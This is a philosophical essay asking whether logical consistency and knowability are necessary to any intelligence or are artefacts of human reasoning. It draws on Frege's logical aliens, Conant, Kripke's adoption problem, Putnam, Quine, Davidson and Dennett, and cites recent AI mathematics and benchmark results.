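# Whether consistency and knowability are necessary to intelligence or artefacts of human reasoning

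## The question and its terms

People mostly try not to contradict themselves, and they expect to be able to find out what they and others think. Philosophers have often taken both habits to reveal something about thinking in general. On one view, nothing could be intelligent unless its thoughts were largely consistent and could be understood. On a rival view, consistency and knowability are features of how humans reason, argue and interpret one another, and another kind of intelligence might lack them. The dispute predates computers and concerns any possible mind, but computers have provided new examples.

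Suppose a computer system solves mathematical problems that have defeated specialists for decades. When a user asks it the same question in two different wordings, it gives answers that cannot both be true. Its engineers cannot explain why it answers as it does. The system offers explanations when asked, but they have no bearing on what it does next. Is the system intelligent, and could anyone ever understand it?

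Parts of this case already exist, though in different systems. In October 2026 the AI company OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or partial progress on 372 open problems in mathematics. It withdrew three of them for errors within a day (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports full solutions for 63% of the problems and complete computer-checked proofs for 42%. It also notes that only ten of the proofs came with the prompts and a summary of the model's attempts. For the rest, a mathematician can follow the proof line by line without knowing how the model arrived at it.

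Unsteady answers are just as easy to find. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The best five models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when a model had to be right every time, over repeated tries and close variants of a question. Most of the wrong answers came from misreading images, so the result is better evidence of unreliability than of contradictory beliefs. The example also assumes that nobody, including the system itself, can explain the system, which is the hardest part of the case to establish for any real machine.

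The British mathematician Alan Turing had already considered that a machine might think in a way unlike a person. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) replaced the question whether machines can think with a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell them apart. He then raised an objection to the game. A man pretending to be a machine would give himself away by slow and faulty arithmetic, even though he can think. Likewise, a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is "very different from what a man does", and so fail the game. Turing called this objection very strong. He replied only that it doesn't matter for a machine that plays the game well, so the game remains a test that a thinking machine could fail.

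Turing made his other remark while deciding what to count as a machine. He wanted to include machines whose builders could not satisfactorily explain how they worked, because they had built them largely by experiment. He soon narrowed the field to digital computers for an unrelated reason: the wider definition threatened to include a human being grown from a single cell. He returned to the idea at the end of the paper, where he says that the teacher of a learning machine will often be largely ignorant of what goes on inside it, though still able to predict some of its behaviour. He argued for neither remark at length, but he did not treat strangeness or obscurity as a reason to withhold the word "thinking".

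### What consistency and knowability mean

The classic statement of the demand for consistency is the law of non-contradiction. In Book IV of the *Metaphysics*, Aristotle stated it as a law about things: the same attribute cannot both belong and not belong to the same subject at the same time and in the same respect. Logicians now write it ¬(p ∧ ¬p), meaning that a statement and its denial are never both true. Aristotle's qualifications exclude cases that only look like contradictions. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle on Non-contradiction*, a man can be a pitcher and not a pitcher if one use of the word means a baseball player and the other a jug.

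The same entry finds two further versions in Aristotle, one about which assertions can be true together and one about what anybody can believe. As a description, the version about belief looks false, since most people hold many conflicting beliefs, especially if the consequences of those beliefs count too. A more charitable reading treats it as a norm that nobody can *rationally* believe a contradiction. Human inconsistency does not refute this norm. The dispute is over whether it applies to every possible thinker or only to thinkers like us.

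In discussions of people and machines the word "consistency" covers at least three properties:

- Logical consistency: holding no set of beliefs that cannot all be true together. Someone who believes that the meeting is on Tuesday, that Tuesday is the 5th and that the meeting is on the 6th lacks it, although any two of those beliefs could be true.
- Coherence: having preferences that form an ordering without cycles, and degrees of belief that obey the rules of probability. A diner who prefers soup to salad, salad to pie and pie to soup lacks it.
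- Stability: giving the same answer to the same question, or an equivalent one, when it comes up again. A witness who remembers a blue car in the morning and a green one in the afternoon lacks it.

A thinker can have one of these without another. A witness who tells the same self-contradictory story every day is stable but inconsistent. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026), which compares nine AI models with human survey respondents, reports a similar case. One model, Scout, repeated its own answers more reliably than people did but also agreed with more pairs of opposing personality statements. On separate questions about values, people gave the same answer across paraphrases about 85% of the time, Scout about 90%, and the other eight models 100%. Opposing personality statements are not strict contradictions, since a person may be talkative at home and reserved at work. Still, a high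 score for repeating answers does not prove that a thinker's beliefs are consistent.

Coherence can also fail on its own. *Normative and Descriptive Rationality* (2018) cites the Linda problem, an experiment by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. Many people judge a woman with a history of activism more likely to be a feminist bank teller than to be a bank teller. This breaks the rules of probability, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Yet these people need not believe both a statement and its denial. Their mistake is in how confident they are in one claim relative to another.

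Hardly anyone thinks that intelligence requires perfection in any of this. Turing called it a fallacy to assume that all the consequences of a fact spring into a mind as soon as the mind meets that fact. A thinker with limited time can hold the three beliefs about the meeting for weeks without comparing them. The serious claims are weaker. One is that a thinker's beliefs must be *largely* consistent, and the other is that a thinker must be disposed to give something up on noticing a clash. A mind full of unnoticed contradictions could meet the second requirement but not the first.

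Knowability is whether a mind can be known, either by itself or by others. Self-access is a system's ability to know its own states and the reasons for what it does, as when a driver knows that she braked because the light was red. Interpretability is the ability of others to work out what a system believes, wants or computes, as when a passenger infers from the braking that the driver saw the light.

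Turing distinguished rules of conduct, such as stopping at red lights, which a person can be conscious of and act on, from laws of behaviour, such as the law that a man will squeak if you pinch him. Scientists find laws of behaviour by observation, and nobody discovers them all by introspection. If self-access meant knowing all the laws of one's own behaviour, no human would have it. A requirement for self-access that humans can meet has to be about knowing one's reasons, and perhaps only some of them.

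Interpretability depends on what the interpreter is allowed to examine. Turing set up a small program on the Manchester computer, using only 1,000 units of storage, that answered any sixteen-figure number with another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from the replies to predict the reply to a number not yet tried. Anyone who had the program, as Turing did, could have worked out each reply by hand, so the machine was opaque only to people who had nothing but its answers. A modern neural network is hard to interpret for a different reason. Its engineers can read every number inside it, but they lack a translation of those numbers into beliefs, aims or steps of reasoning.

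Turing's program also helps to show that consistency and knowability are separate. It is consistent because it follows a fixed rule for turning numbers into other numbers, yet an outsider may be unable to work out the rule. A gambler who insists that a coin has no memory, and then that tails is now due, contradicts himself in a way that any onlooker can follow. Showing that every intelligence must have one of these properties therefore does not show that it must have the other.

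### What "necessary" and "artefact" mean

The claim that a property is necessary to intelligence can have quite different strengths, as a comparison with swimming animals shows. Gills are part of what zoologists mean by a fish, so a fish without gills is ruled out by definition. A streamlined shape isn't part of the meaning of "fast swimmer", but sharks, dolphins and penguins have all evolved one because water resists other shapes more. Most fast swimmers also have backbones, but squid swim fast without them.

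Consistency might be constitutive of intelligence, so that nothing without it would count as intelligent. Gottlob Frege, the founder of modern logic, considered beings whose laws of thought contradict ours, and philosophers who take the constitutive view doubt that such "logical aliens" can be imagined as thinkers. Consistency might instead be something a system needs in order to succeed, perhaps because contradictory beliefs or circular preferences repeatedly lead to losses. Or it might be common among capable systems without being necessary for either intelligence or success.

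Each kind of claim needs different evidence. No survey of capable systems can establish a constitutive claim, and an apparent counterexample rarely refutes one, because defenders can reply that the system was never intelligent. A claim that success forces systems to have a property needs an account of the penalty for lacking it, and is weakened if some system does well for a long time without having the property or incurring the penalty. The claim that consistency is common can be settled by counting the systems that are consistent.

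The term "artefact of human reasoning" is just as ambiguous. It means a feature that seems general only because of how humans think, argue or interpret, and these are three different sources. The first is the brain. Humans have a single body and a small working memory, and a creature like that may need to settle on one picture of its situation before it acts, while a creature with many bodies would not. The second is the practice of arguing. People hold each other to what they have said, and anyone caught in a contradiction loses the argument, so a being that never had to defend itself to others might have no use for consistency. The third is the method of interpretation. When a friend says "it's raining and it isn't", most listeners conclude that it is drizzling. They apply the principle of charity, the rule that an interpreter must take a speaker to be mostly consistent and mostly right.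 An observer who follows this rule will find consistent thinkers everywhere, partly because the rule adds some of the consistency.

These suspicions need different tests. If the brain is the source, researchers can look for exceptions in other animals and machines. If arguing is the source, a language model that avoids contradiction is weak evidence that intelligence requires consistency, since the model learned from a great deal of human argument and could have picked up the habit there. If interpretation is the source, observing behaviour will not settle the matter until someone finds a way to describe it without assuming consistency.

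The standards researchers use to judge machines may also be artefacts of human reasoning. *Normative and Descriptive Rationality* argues that AI research's seemingly neutral ideal of rationality is based on a description of how humans reason, because the field set out to build machines that reason as people do. The paper allows for exceptions such as AIXI, a mathematical ideal of a perfect reasoner that is not based on human psychology. A human origin would not settle whether a standard is necessary to intelligence. People developed arithmetic for their own purposes, but another species might still need it to keep accurate accounts. Consistency could likewise have come to humans through argument and still be necessary for every successful thinker.

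### Two definitions of intelligence

Which kind of necessity is even available depends on what "intelligence" means. The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, started from ten definitions by psychologists and looked for what they had in common: an individual dealing with an environment, some notion of success, and the ability to cope with situations that the individual could not have foreseen. The result was the sentence "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They also gave it a mathematical form:

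Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, and the sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could simulate and whose total reward is limited. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that generates the environment, so simple environments count for more than complicated ones.

The formula does not refer to beliefs, reasons or explanations. Legg and Hutter treat intelligence as the effect of whatever capacities produce success, "some of which humans may not have". The philosopher Ned Block had described a machine that can carry on any conversation by looking up each reply in a gigantic table. Legg and Hutter accept that such a machine would be highly intelligent if it did well across a wide range of environments, however absurd its design. It is doubtful that a table has beliefs, and if it has none, there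 is no question of whether they are consistent. Any link between intelligence and either consistency or knowability therefore has to come from outside the definition, for example from a proof or an observation that inconsistent agents lose reward.

Even this definition reflects human preferences. Its weighting by simplicity comes from Occam's razor, the maxim that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Legg and Hutter defend the weighting partly by arguing that people generally consider it rational to follow this maxim. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) accepts the link between intelligence and performance in decisions but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. A critic could fairly ask whether the preference for simplicity is itself an artefact of human reasoning.

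Other definitions centre on reasoning. Legg and Hutter quote the psychologist Lewis Terman, who defined intelligence as the ability to think abstractly, David Wechsler, who included the ability to "think rationally", and a statement by 52 experts that lists reasoning first among the abilities involved. They argue that their own definition already covers these abilities, because an agent without them would reach fewer of its goals. That is a prediction about what success requires, and it could be false for some agent unlike us. Their companion list, *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (2007), includes a definition from the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, "the ability to solve hard problems". Minsky saw no need for an intelligent system to be consistent. That view is harder to hold if intelligence is defined as reasoning. Reasoning involves treating some claims as ruling out others, so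 the definition may itself require at least some respect for consistency.

The two definitions therefore give different results for the system that solves hard problems and contradicts itself. Under Legg and Hutter's measure, it is intelligent to the extent that it succeeds, and its contradictions matter only where they reduce its success. Under a definition based on reasoning, the contradictions count directly against it, and its mathematical results leave open whether it reasons or produces proofs some other way.

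Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, follows the philosopher Rudolf Carnap in thinking it a bad question to ask which definition is correct. Carnap held that when scientists replace a loose everyday concept with an exact one, the replacement can be more or less satisfactory, but it makes little sense to call it right or wrong. He judged a replacement by its similarity to the old concept, its exactness, its usefulness and its simplicity. His example was "fish", which once included whales until zoologists narrowed the term. The change improved zoology without changing anything about whales. Similarly, a philosopher can reserve the word "intelligent" for things that reason consistently, but that doesn't change what a machine that proves theorems and contradicts itself can do. For the constitutive view to be more than a decision about a word, its defenders have to show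 that a thing without consistency would have no thoughts at all, whatever anyone called it.

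## The view that logic is a condition of all thought

The modern dispute over whether every thinker must respect logic grew partly out of an argument about God. Medieval theologians believed that God can do all things, so they had to decide whether God could make a contradiction true. Thomas Aquinas answered that God can do everything that is possible. He held that being unable to make "a man who is an ass" is no weakness in God, because the phrase describes nothing that could be made. *The Search for Logically Alien Thought* (Conant, 1991) traces the argument from Aquinas to the twentieth century.

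René Descartes thought that Aquinas's answer still limited God's power. He held in his letters that God freely chose the laws of logic and arithmetic and could have made contradictories true together. Humans cannot conceive of this only because God gave them minds that can't. Descartes would not say that God is unable to make 1 and 2 add up to something other than 3, only that his own mind could not conceive of such a sum. His view is the oldest form of the claim that consistency is an artefact of human reasoning. It implies that people who find a contradiction unthinkable learn only how their minds work, not what is possible.

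It is hard to see how anyone can believe in a possibility that nobody can understand. Descartes replied that people can know God could have made contradictions true without grasping what that would be like, just as they can touch a mountain without being able to put their arms around it. The philosopher A. W. Moore doubts that this was Descartes's settled view and treats the passages expressing it as aberrations.

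In the late nineteenth century, the German logician Benno Erdmann held a version of Descartes's view that did not involve God. He thought that the laws of logic bind minds like ours, and that a different kind of mind might obey other laws. Philosophers call this psychologism because it treats the laws of logic as facts about psychology. It is easier to believe than Descartes's view, since few people doubt that human minds have a particular make-up and could have had a different one.

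The reply to Descartes began with Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz, who argued that every act of will needs a prior reason. If God chose the laws of logic before there were any, God had no reason for the choice and no understanding of it. On Conant's reading, God's activity would then be a mere string of events, without wisdom or freedom. Leibniz concluded that logic belongs to God's understanding and does not depend on God's will. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he also held that everyone tacitly relies on the law of non-contradiction, because all inquiry would stop if it made no difference whether one said yes or no.

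Leibniz's argument also works without God. Anything that chooses has to distinguish doing a thing from not doing it. This constrains minds, but only loosely. A shopper who decides to buy bread must treat buying it as ruling out not buying it, though her beliefs about the price of bread may still conflict.

Immanuel Kant applied the point to any understanding, human or not, when he called logic the science of the necessary rules of the understanding. He thought deriving these rules from psychology was as absurd as deriving morality from life, because observation shows only how people do think, while logic concerns how they ought to think. He also objected that a person who says "I am so made that I cannot think otherwise" gives the sceptic everything the sceptic wants, because a compulsion to believe something is no reason to think it true. Kant made this second objection about his basic concepts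 of experience, such as cause, and Conant extends it to the laws of logic.

The rules Kant had in mind govern only the form of thoughts and imply nothing about the world. Bruno, in *Logical and Moral Aliens within Us*, quotes Kant's claim that whatever conflicts with the principle of contradiction is "not even a thought", but points out that Kant found another sort of alien thinkable: the metaphysician who claims knowledge of things beyond all possible experience. Such a person breaks Kant's rules for knowing objects but obeys the rules of logic, and Kant believed that human reason naturally tends towards this error. A mind could therefore be very strange by Kant's standards and still count as a mind.

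### Frege's unknown kind of madness

Frege attacked psychologism in the introduction to *The Basic Laws of Arithmetic* (1893), with Erdmann as his main target. He distinguished two readings of the law of identity. On the first, people in 1893 find it impossible to acknowledge an object as different from itself. On the second, every object is identical with itself. Frege called the first, which describes people at a particular time, a law of taking-to-be-true. He called the second a law of truth, since it would remain true even if everyone came to deny it.

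Frege then imagined beings whose laws of thought contradict ours. Erdmann, Frege argued, would have to say that those laws hold for them and ours for us. Frege said he would call their thinking "a hitherto unknown kind of madness".

Conant presents the reasoning behind this remark as a series of dilemmas. Suppose the aliens deny that a stone is identical with itself. We can ask whether they or we are right. If Erdmann accepts the question, he admits that there is a truth of the matter beyond what each population finds compelling, and he has given up psychologism. If he rejects it, he cannot say that his own theory is true of both populations. He can say only that people like him cannot help believing it, and the aliens may feel no such compulsion.

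Disagreement depends on logic, because two people disagree when what one asserts rules out what the other asserts, and ruling out is a logical notion. An opponent who gives up talk of truth, and records only that the aliens accept some sentences and humans accept others, therefore cannot say that the two sides disagree. Without the notion of ruling out, the aliens' utterances differ from ours only as one noise differs from another, and we have no reason left to believe that the aliens are thinking.

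This argument is strong against anyone who claims to have discovered a rival logic in use, because describing the discovery requires saying what conflicts with what. It is weaker against the bare possibility of a mind that nobody has managed to interpret. It shows that an observer needs logic to report a disagreement, but a defender of Frege also has to argue, perhaps using the principle of charity, that the mind being observed needs logic to think.

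### Conant's difficulty and Wittgenstein's answer

Conant finds a problem in Frege's position. Frege thought that a person judges in two stages, first grasping a thought and then deciding whether it is true. To judge that there are no logical aliens, Frege must therefore grasp the thought that there are some. To call them mad, he must have some idea of whom he is calling mad. Yet he also says that the laws of logic prescribe how one must think "if one is to think at all". If that is right, the phrase "illogical thinker" describes nothing, so Frege has no thought to grasp or reject.

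Adding "it is false that" to a nonsensical sentence does not give it a meaning. "The meeting is but or Tuesday" is meaningless, and so is "It is false that the meeting is but or Tuesday". So if psychologism is nonsense, Frege's denial of it seems to be nonsense too.

Ludwig Wittgenstein accepted this result. On Conant's reading of the *Tractatus Logico-Philosophicus* (1921), nobody has yet given the question about illogical thought a sense. On this reading, logic does not confine thought, and people who wonder what lies outside it have failed to give their words a meaning. Other readers, including Peter Hacker and Peter Geach, think Wittgenstein believed that sentences can somehow convey deep truths about logic that they cannot state. Conant objects that this brings back Descartes's mountain, which we can touch but which is too big to grasp.

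If Conant reads Wittgenstein correctly, Wittgenstein does not support the view that all thought must be logical, though philosophers often cite him for it. "Every possible thinker obeys logic" would have no more content than "some possible thinker does not", so neither defenders nor opponents of the constitutive view would be stating a thesis.

The collection *The Logical Alien* (2020) brought together replies to Conant and his answers to them. Spinelli reviews the dispute in *Sofia Miguens (Ed.): The Logical Alien*. In the collection, Peter Sullivan argues that Frege was closer to Kant than most readers think. Barry Stroud doubts Conant's account of Frege and questions whether anyone can explain necessary truths. Conant replies to Stroud that Frege did hold two conflicting views, since he believed the axioms of logic are truths with content but treated their denial as unintelligible. Conant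 thinks the second view is wiser.

Spinelli's own objection is to the assumption, which Conant shares with Frege and Wittgenstein, that to grasp a thought is to grasp what the world would be like if it were true and what it would be like if it were false. Edmund Husserl, the founder of phenomenology, did not require this. He distinguished nonsense, such as "but or home", from absurdity, such as "round square". Nobody can see or imagine a round square, but people can still think about round squares. They can wonder whether there are any, conclude that there are none and explain why.

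Mathematical practice supports Husserl's view. To prove that there is no largest prime number, a mathematician supposes that there is one and works out what would follow, and the supposition has to mean something for anything to follow from it. If that is right, the question about logical aliens makes sense after all, though it doesn't follow that there could be any. Frege could use Husserl's distinction to say, without contradicting himself, that a logical alien is as impossible as a round square, but he would still have to prove it.

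### A condition of thinking or a rule for it

Frege called the laws of logic standards for our thinking, but he also wrote that anyone who refuses to acknowledge them must "abandon judgement altogether". These remarks are in tension. A person can fall short of a standard, but if illogical thinking isn't thinking, nobody can think illogically, and there are no errors for the standard to correct.

*Do Logical Aliens Think?* (Willert, 2024) describes how interpreters have read Frege. At one extreme, an activity counts as thinking only if every part of it applies the laws of logic correctly. Willert finds this reading in Conant and David Cerbone, although neither endorses the view, and objects that under it no simple blunder would count as thought. At the other extreme, Gordon Baker and Peter Hacker take Frege to believe that logical aliens do think, but very badly.

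Willert defends a position between them. A thinker must be *sensitive* to the basic laws and acknowledge their authority, but need not always obey them. A chess player who absent-mindedly moves a knight illegally is still playing chess, but someone who rejects all the rules for moving the pieces is not. Willert adds that Frege's demand concerns judging, which means taking something to be true. Merely understanding a contradiction breaks no rule, and a person must understand one to reject it.

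Of the three positions, only this one fits ordinary people, who often contradict themselves and are usually bothered when someone points it out. It also makes the requirement much easier to meet, since a mind full of unnoticed contradictions could satisfy it. But it leaves vague how many of the laws a thinker must acknowledge, and which ones. The philosopher John Searle, from whom Willert takes the comparison with games, says only that players must follow a large subset of the rules.

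Any list of logical laws that all thought requires should be short. Intuitionist mathematicians do not accept the law of excluded middle, which says that every statement is either true or false, and, as Spinelli remarks, nobody seriously claims that they have stopped thinking. Graham Priest and others who believe that some contradictions are true also clearly think carefully about the matter, although the law of non-contradiction looks more secure than excluded middle because the very idea of disagreement seems to depend on it.

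Hanna (2006), a more recent defender of the Kantian view, argues in *Rationality and Logic* that all and only rational animals have an innate faculty for logic. On his account, this faculty contains a single "protologic", distinct from every textbook system, that people use to construct all of them, classical or not. This would explain how classical logicians and their rivals can follow each other's proofs. Hanna also distinguishes an ideal standard of rationality, which a rational creature can fail to meet, from a minimal one, which it must meet to be rational at all.

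The thesis applies only to rational animals, which Hanna defines as animals that follow rules, give reasons and have concepts of strict necessity, such as certainty and unconditional obligation. It would not be surprising if every such creature had a capacity for logic. The definition also requires consciousness, so the thesis would not cover a machine that made valid inferences without being conscious. Hanna rejects Erdmann's kind of psychologism as self-refuting, but Erdmann would also expect humans to have an innate logical faculty, so finding one in every human would not show which of them was right about other minds.

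### The tortoise and the raven

Another argument starts from what it takes to draw a conclusion. In a dialogue from 1895, Lewis Carroll had a tortoise accept two premises about a triangle but refuse the conclusion that two of its sides are equal. Achilles asks the tortoise to also accept that if the premises are true, the conclusion must be true. The tortoise agrees and adds this statement to its premises, but still doesn't draw the conclusion. Achilles then adds another statement connecting the longer list to the conclusion, and the process continues without end because the tortoise accepts each new statement but never makes an inference.

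The philosopher Saul Kripke turned this into an argument about changing one's logic, and Romina Padró, who now publishes as Birman, named it the adoption problem. Fairbank and Hlobil (2025), in *The Adoption Problem in the Philosophy of Logic*, illustrate it with a person who cannot infer the instances of a general statement. She believes that all ravens are black. Someone shows her a closed box with a raven inside and asks what colour the raven is, and she doesn't know. A friend then teaches her the principle that all universal statements imply each of their instances. She trusts the friend and accepts the principle, but when asked again, she still doesn't know the raven's colour.

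She cannot use the principle, because it is itself a universal statement. To apply it, she would have to move from "all universal statements imply their instances" to "this statement about ravens implies its instances", which is the kind of step she cannot take. If she could take it, she would not have needed the principle. Padró argues that the same holds for modus ponens, the rule for inferring "q" from "if p then q" and "p". Reasoners cannot acquire such rules by accepting them, because they cannot apply what they have accepted unless they already have the rules.

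Kripke argued against the idea, which he traced to W. V. O. Quine, that a logic is a scientific theory that people can adopt and test like any other. The abstract of his paper on PhilArchive singles out Hilary Putnam's proposal to adopt a non-classical logic to solve problems in quantum mechanics.

Critics have challenged the argument in several ways. Fairbank and Hlobil report that Michael Devitt and Jillian Rose Roberts propose that inferring is a skill like any other, which the raven woman could learn from a coach who told her what to infer and when until she could do it alone. Corine Besson thinks that she needs only to recognise that two patterns are the same, which isn't yet logic. Cohnitz and Nicolai (2021) argue that the regress does not arise for every rule, and not for the rules that matter in real disputes over revising logic. Paul Boghossian and Crispin Wright, in *Kripke, Quine,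 the ‘Adoption Problem’ and the Empirical Conception of Logic* (2024), consider Kripke's assumptions natural but resistible, then give a second argument for something close to his conclusion for many basic principles.

The coach example is a good answer to the claim that nobody could acquire a basic rule. But it doesn't affect the point that matters for other minds, which is that believing statements is never enough for reasoning. Any thinker that reasons must at some stage move from one thought to another without consulting a further belief about whether that step is allowed.

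That is a requirement on all reasoners, but it doesn't specify which transitions they must make or prevent them from revising their logic. Fiore (2022), in *What the Adoption Problem Does Not Show*, argues that the problem does not entail that logic is unrevisable, and Fairbank and Hlobil note that it concerns only the adoption of new principles, so a reasoner might still drop old ones. The requirement has even less to do with consistency, since someone who applies modus ponens faultlessly to contradictory beliefs will only arrive at more contradictions.

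### A truth that nobody could rationally give up

Putnam later moved partly away from the position that Kripke had attacked. He had once held, with Quine, that it could be rational to give up any given truth. His chief evidence was geometry. People had thought it inconceivable that space could be finite but have no boundary, until general relativity made sense of the idea and gave scientists a reason to accept it. The laws of logic might likewise seem secure only because nobody has yet thought of the theory that will overturn them.

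Putnam (1978), in *There Is at Least One A Priori Truth*, found an exception in the statement that not every statement is both true and false. Nobody could have said beforehand what the new theory of geometry would be, but we already know that a theory on which every statement is both true and false must consist of every statement together with its negation. It would include the claims that the earth is round and that it isn't, and the predictions that Putnam's hand has five fingers, that it has seven, and that it has neither number. No future Einstein could make this theory reasonable by filling in the details, because none are left.

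An opponent might accept the sentence "every statement is both true and false" but refuse to apply it to any particular statement, much as the raven woman does with her principle. Putnam answers that such a person no longer means anything like what other people mean by the sentence. He also grants that some causal process might lead people to change their minds about the laws of logic, but claims that no rational argument could.

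Putnam illustrated the point with a box containing a sheet of paper. If he predicts that the paper is a shade of red nobody has ever seen, the audience cannot picture it but would accept this as a real prediction. If he predicts that the paper is both red and not red, all over and in the same sense, they would not accept it as one. He thought this second prediction "simply asserts what cannot possibly be the case" and is not gibberish. This is close to Husserl's view of the round square. Putnam later changed his mind again and sided with Wittgenstein, holding that a reason for thinking that logic is not mistaken would exclude nothing.

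The earlier argument is persuasive, but the principle it supports is much weaker than the law of non-contradiction. A thinker satisfies it by taking at least one statement to be false and not also true. Someone with three conflicting beliefs about the date of a meeting does that easily, and so would a machine that proved theorems but contradicted itself whenever a user reworded a question. Putnam knew his claim was this weak, and in the same paper he did not withdraw his proposal that quantum mechanics requires physicists to give up one of the classical laws of logic.

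The rule of explosion does not by itself turn this small principle into a demand for complete consistency. Under that rule, which is part of classical logic, anything follows from a contradiction, so if a person believes one contradiction, Putnam's absurd theory follows from what she believes. But she need not believe everything that follows from her beliefs. People who are muddled about the date of a meeting do not go on to believe unrelated absurdities. To show that consistency is a condition of thought, a philosopher would have to show that a thinker who accepts the premises must also draw the conclusion, which Carroll's tortoise does not do.

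## The view that a mind must be interpretable to count as one

Frege's argument did not show that aliens would need logic to think. Several twentieth-century philosophers tried to fill this gap by asking how anyone finds out what a stranger believes. They answered that an interpreter has to treat the stranger as mostly consistent, and that nothing has beliefs unless someone could interpret it this way. If they are right, anything that thinks must be interpretable, and therefore mostly consistent.

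### Translating "and" and "or"

In *Word and Object* (1960), Quine imagined a linguist among people whose language nobody has translated. She can only utter sentences and see whether people assent or dissent. Quine thought this was enough to find their words for "not", "and" and "or". A word means "not" if it turns short sentences that people assent to into sentences they dissent from, and vice versa. A word that joins two short sentences means "and" if people assent to the whole exactly when they would assent to each part, and "or" if they dissent from the whole exactly when they would dissent from each part. The test sentences have to be short because long ones confuse people.

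Suppose the linguist already knows how the islanders say "it is raining", "it is windy" and "not". She keeps hearing a joining word, "ven", and guesses that it means "and". Then an islander assents to "It is raining ven it is not raining". If her guess is right, he has contradicted himself. Before reporting that the islanders ignore logic, she tries "It is raining ven it is windy" in different weather. They assent when it is both raining and windy and dissent when it is neither, which fits both "and" and "or". On a day with rain but no wind, they assent. So "ven" means "or", and the islander had agreed only that it was either raining or not.

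Quine concluded that when a translation has people asserting plain contradictions, the translation is probably bad, because beyond a certain point a speaker is less likely to be silly than to have been mistranslated. He compared this maxim with what the philosopher N. L. Wilson had called the principle of charity. He was arguing against the doctrine of "prelogical mentality", which the anthropologist Lucien Lévy-Bruhl had proposed and eventually gave up. Speakers of the same language also follow the maxim with each other. If someone answers "Yes and no", listeners assume that she is taking the question in two senses.

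The case is harder if "ven" passes every test for "and" but the islanders still assent to "It is raining ven it is not raining". Quine's tests rule this out, because anyone who assents to the combined sentence must assent to both parts, and anyone who assents to "it is not raining" must dissent from "it is raining". The linguist would have to decide that one of the words has a special use here, perhaps for drizzle. A successful translation is still partly a discovery about the speakers, even though Quine wrote that better translation "imposes our logic upon them" and may seem to have made contradiction impossible by definition. If the islanders assented and dissented at random, none of their words would pass any of the tests.

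The argument covers only part of logic. Quine could not find a similar test for "all", because a speaker's assent doesn't show whether a word applies to rabbits or to brief stages in the lives of rabbits. The tests also rule out only contradictions that a speaker would accept in a single short sentence. Someone with three conflicting beliefs about the date of a meeting could pass every test.

### Davidson's interpreter

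Donald Davidson applied Quine's approach to a whole language at once. His interpreter starts by finding out which sentences a speaker holds true. That depends on what the sentences mean to her and what she believes about the world. The interpreter could use the meanings to work out her beliefs, or her beliefs to work out much of what her words mean, but he starts out knowing neither, so he has to work out both together.

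*On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (Davidson, 1974) gives an everyday example. A ketch sails past and your friend says, "Look at that handsome yawl." Ketches and yawls differ in the position of the smaller mast. Either your friend has misjudged where the mast is, or he uses "yawl" for what you call a ketch. If his eyesight is good and he has a clear view, he probably uses the word differently. You can work this out only because you take most of his other words and beliefs for granted.

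Davidson proposed that an interpreter of an unknown language, who has nothing to take for granted, begin by assuming general agreement with its speakers. If they hold a certain sentence true mostly when it is raining, the interpreter tries "it is raining" as its translation. As the theory grows, he revises it to allow for mistakes he can explain, such as a man indoors taking a garden sprinkler for rain. Davidson said that this assumption, called charity, "is not an option" but a requirement, because until the interpreter has matched many sentences, he has no grounds for saying the speaker is wrong about anything.

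This led Davidson to deny that anyone can make sense of a language that could never be translated. A quick argument for this is that any evidence that we could not interpret some activity would also be evidence that the activity was not speech. Davidson accepted the conclusion but thought that reaching it this way was mere stipulation. In his longer argument, he considered what besides translatability could make something a language. Philosophers had suggested that a language organises experience or fits it. Davidson argued that organising experience means sorting familiar things such as buttons and toes, and that a language able to do this would be much like ours. He also argued that to fit all possible experience is just to be true. A completely alien set of concepts would therefore have to be "largely true but not translatable".

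Davidson then drew on the work of the logician Alfred Tarski, who required a theory of truth for a language to yield, for every sentence, a statement such as "'Schnee ist weiss' is true if and only if snow is white". The second half translates the German sentence into the language of the theory. Davidson took this to show that we can't understand truth in a language apart from translation into one we know. Without translation, we have no reason to call the alien's noises true, or to call them a language.

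Davidson also considered a possible counterexample, in which we can translate Saturnian and Saturnians can translate Plutonian, but we cannot translate Plutonian ourselves. He asked how we would know that the Saturnians were translating anything. If they seemed to tell us so, we should wonder whether we had understood them correctly.

### Dennett's intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett developed a version that does not depend on language. *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (Stich, 2011) quotes a long passage in which Dennett describes three ways of predicting a chess computer's next move. An observer could trace the electricity through the circuits, or work out the move from the program. If both are too complicated, she can ask what a good move would be, given the information the computer has about the game, and predict that it will make that move. Dennett calls this last method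 the intentional stance, and he defines an intentional system as anything whose behaviour can be usefully predicted this way.

To use this stance on an animal or a person, an observer works out what it ought to believe, given its senses and history, and what it ought to want, given its needs. She then predicts that it will act rationally on those beliefs and desires. Consistency matters to the prediction because someone who believed both that a door was locked and that it was not would have a reason to fetch the key and a reason not to.

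The internal workings make no difference. Dennett imagines a robot, Sally, that acts as a woman called Mary does but runs on a different program. Whatever beliefs help to predict Mary will help to predict Sally. Turing's small program on the Manchester computer, by contrast, would not count as a mind, because nobody could guess its next number by asking what it would be reasonable to say.

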